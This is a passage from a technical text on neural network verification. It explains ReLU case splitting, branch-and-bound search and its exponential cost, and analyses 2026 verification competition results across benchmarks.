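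If the input and output constraints are linear, fixing each of the N ReLU nodes as active or inactive leaves a linear program. Its constraints are the input constraints, one sign condition for each node, and the output conditions of the counterexample query. There are at most 2^N such programs, so a search that solves each one in exact arithmetic always ends with an answer.

Without the sign conditions, a tool may split every node and still fail to prove a true property. In the earlier comparison of two identical nodes, the tool has to show that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is at most 0.1 for x between −1 and 1. Splitting both nodes produces a case in which the first is active and the second inactive. The difference is then x, which reaches 1 in this range, so a tool that ignores the sign conditions cannot prove the bound and has no nodes left to split. The conditions x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 leave only x =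 0, where the difference is 0. α,β-CROWN builds such conditions into its bounds, and on smaller networks it can also use a mixed-integer program.

The number of cases depends heavily on the order of the splits. Suppose a tool has to prove that the tournament's output is at most 1.1. If it splits on the final first, the output equals the winner of one semi-final, and the other half no longer matters. If it keeps working down from the final in this way, it needs only 32 cases. If it starts with the first round and works upwards, it has to fix all 31 nodes in every case, which gives more than 2 billion cases.

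No known order avoids exponential growth on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. The competition benchmark sat_relu turns random logical formulas with up to 100 variables into networks. Each input ranges from 0 to 1 and stands for a true-or-false variable. One output reaches 1 only if the formula is satisfied, and another is positive if any input is neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that answers the query also decides whether the formula is satisfiable. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 instances in 2026, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can still have many easy instances.

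A complete verifier can still fail to settle a property within a time limit. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, PyRAT's developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks given enough time. A year later, PyRAT settled 8 of the 80 Lyapunov stability instances, which concern a network with only 275 parameters.

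Branching never makes sines, products and other smooth functions linear, so it restores only a weaker guarantee for them. On a bounded box, the search ends if the property holds with some margin or if some input clearly violates it. It may run forever only if the expression's minimum is exactly zero.

This guarantee also takes a lot of computation. If the error on a small box is at most K times its side length and the margin is m, the sides have to be shorter than m/K, so n inputs of width 1 can require about (K/m)ⁿ boxes. If K/m is 10, that is 100,000 boxes for five inputs and 10²⁰ for twenty.

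### The 2026 competition with and without branching

SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline, shows how far a tool gets without branching. It searches for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN on all 24 benchmarks in the regular track. Each result gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples.

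| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | Settled by no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| challenging_certified_training_2026 | 60 | 0 + 11 | 27 + 11 | 21 |
| cifar100_2024 | 200 | 0 + 33 | 127 + 33 | 39 or 40 |
| traffic_signs_recognition_2023 | 45 | – | 0 + 36 | up to 9 |
| cora_2024 | 180 | 21 + 126 | 25 + 127 | 27 |
| tinyimagenet_2024 | 200 | 0 + 35 | 139 + 38 | up to 22 |
| yolo_2023 | 72 | 8 + 0 | 66 + 0 | up to 6 |
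| cgan2026 | 21 | – | 8 + 12 | up to 1 |
| soundnessbench_2026 | 60 | 11 + 0 | 14 + 45 | up to 1 |
| ml4acopf_2024 | 69 | 17 + 0 | 62 + 6 | up to 1 |
| metaroom_2023 | 100 | – | 93 + 6 | up to 1 |
| vit_2023 | 200 | – | 123 + 0 | 0 (disputable) |
| acasxu_2023 | 186 | 54 + 38 | 139 + 47 | 0 |
| cersyve | 12 | 0 + 6 | 6 + 6 | 0 |
| collins_rul_cnn_2022 | 62 | – | 45 + 17 | 0 |
| dist_shift_2023 | 72 | 53 + 8 | 64 + 8 | 0 |
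| linearizenn_2024 | 60 | 14 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 0 |
| lsnc_relu | 80 | – | 68 + 12 | 0 |
| malbeware | 150 | 120 + 29 | 121 + 29 | 0 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 26 + 0 | 194 + 0 | 0 |
| relusplitter_2026 | 120 | 28 + 24 | 96 + 24 | 0 |
| safenlp_2024 | 1,080 | 161 + 662 | 418 + 662 | 0 |
| sat_relu | 100 | 31 + 34 | 50 + 50 | 0 |
| tllverifybench_2023 | 32 | – | 20 + 12 | 0 |
| vggnet16_2022 | 18 | – | 18 + 0 | 0 |

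"Up to" means the figure could be lower if another tool solved an instance that the best tool missed. A dash means Ladner and colleagues list no result. SuperSimple probably failed to run on at least some of those eight benchmarks. On collins_rul_cnn_2022, for example, it has no counterexamples, although several other tools found them in under a second.

On the 16 benchmarks where both tools have results, SuperSimple found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 versus 1,087) but only 34% as many proofs (544 versus 1,607). Simple attacks therefore find most of the violations, but most of the proofs require stronger methods.

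The tools differ in more than branching. SuperSimple ran without a graphics card, and α,β-CROWN also adds joint inequalities to its relaxations. The designers of cifar100_2024 and tinyimagenet_2024 had removed properties that plain CROWN could prove, which partly explains SuperSimple's zeros on those benchmarks. On malbeware, a malware classification benchmark, however, α,β-CROWN's additional methods produced only one more proof.

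Branching can help with counterexamples as well. The designers of soundnessbench_2026 hid violations where gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find them. SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. (It also gave one answer there that the organisers counted as incorrect.)

On vit_2023, which tests the robustness of small vision transformers, ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties, although it came tenth overall, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had filtered out properties with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. On dist_shift_2023, where violations are known, ACT lost points on seven of the eight violated properties. If ACT's vit_2023 proofs are wrong, up to 77 of the transformer properties remain open.

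### Which instances stay open

Between 87 and 129 of the 3,373 regular-track instances (2.6% to 3.8%) had no answer from any tool. Without ACT's transformer results, the upper figure rises to 206 (6.1%).

The open instances do not have unusually complicated properties. Up to 119 of the 129 come from five image benchmarks that test only local robustness (those at the top of the table, excluding yolo_2023). By contrast, α,β-CROWN settled all 245 instances of the extended track, including the relational and nonlinear ones.

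Network size only partly explains the pattern. The network in vggnet16_2022 has 138 million parameters, more than any other in the competition, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network stable.

Verifiers can handle a wide input set if the network has few inputs. The networks in cersyve check safety certificates for control systems over the whole state space, which has two to six dimensions. Three tools settled all 12 instances, but another tool, SuperSimple, could not prove any of the six that hold. In tllverifybench_2023, the property covers the whole square in which both inputs range from −2 to 2, and five tools settled every instance.

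The same property can also be much harder to prove on one network than on another of the same size. The first 60 instances of cora_2024 appear to cycle through three networks that share an architecture but differ in training. Tools proved all 20 properties of one network but settled only one of 20 for another. In relusplitter_2026, the designers rewrite networks to compute the same function with more unstable nodes, which makes the same property harder to prove.

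The effect of ε also depends on how the network was trained. Before selecting the instances for challenging_certified_training_2026, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each of six networks. For two networks trained on small colour photographs with ε = 2/255, the tool timed out 658 times on the standard version and 1,433 times on the wider one. For networks trained and tested with ε = 8/255, it timed out only 134 and 132 times, although the boxes were four times as wide. Training for larger changes probably made these networks easier to analyse, but they classified only about 57% of the test images correctly, compared with about 84% for the others.

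The share of open instances depends on how people chose the benchmarks. Kaulen deliberately included 18 properties on which α,β-CROWN had already timed out after 1,000 seconds, so the 21 open instances in that benchmark are unsurprising. The share also depends on the time limits, and cora_2024 allows an average of only 30 seconds per instance.

The competition also provides little evidence about whole-domain properties of large image networks, because its image benchmarks use restricted sets of inputs. TwoSafe's result for activity recognition is a rare whole-domain proof with hundreds of inputs, but it holds only for very small changes.

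### Timeouts in exact search

SMT-based verifiers run into the same exponential growth. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days. Reluplex and Z3 both accepted ACAS Xu queries that they then failed to decide, so an SMT solver does not necessarily decide every formula it accepts.

Branch and bound can give a more useful partial result if it runs out of time. The algorithm that Bunel and colleagues describe keeps the lowest output it has found and a lower bound on the output over the inputs it has not excluded. The true minimum lies between these two numbers. If a property requires an output to stay above zero and the search stops with a lower bound of −0.02, the tool has proved that the output never falls below −0.02. An engineer who can tolerate that shortfall may not need a proof of the original property.
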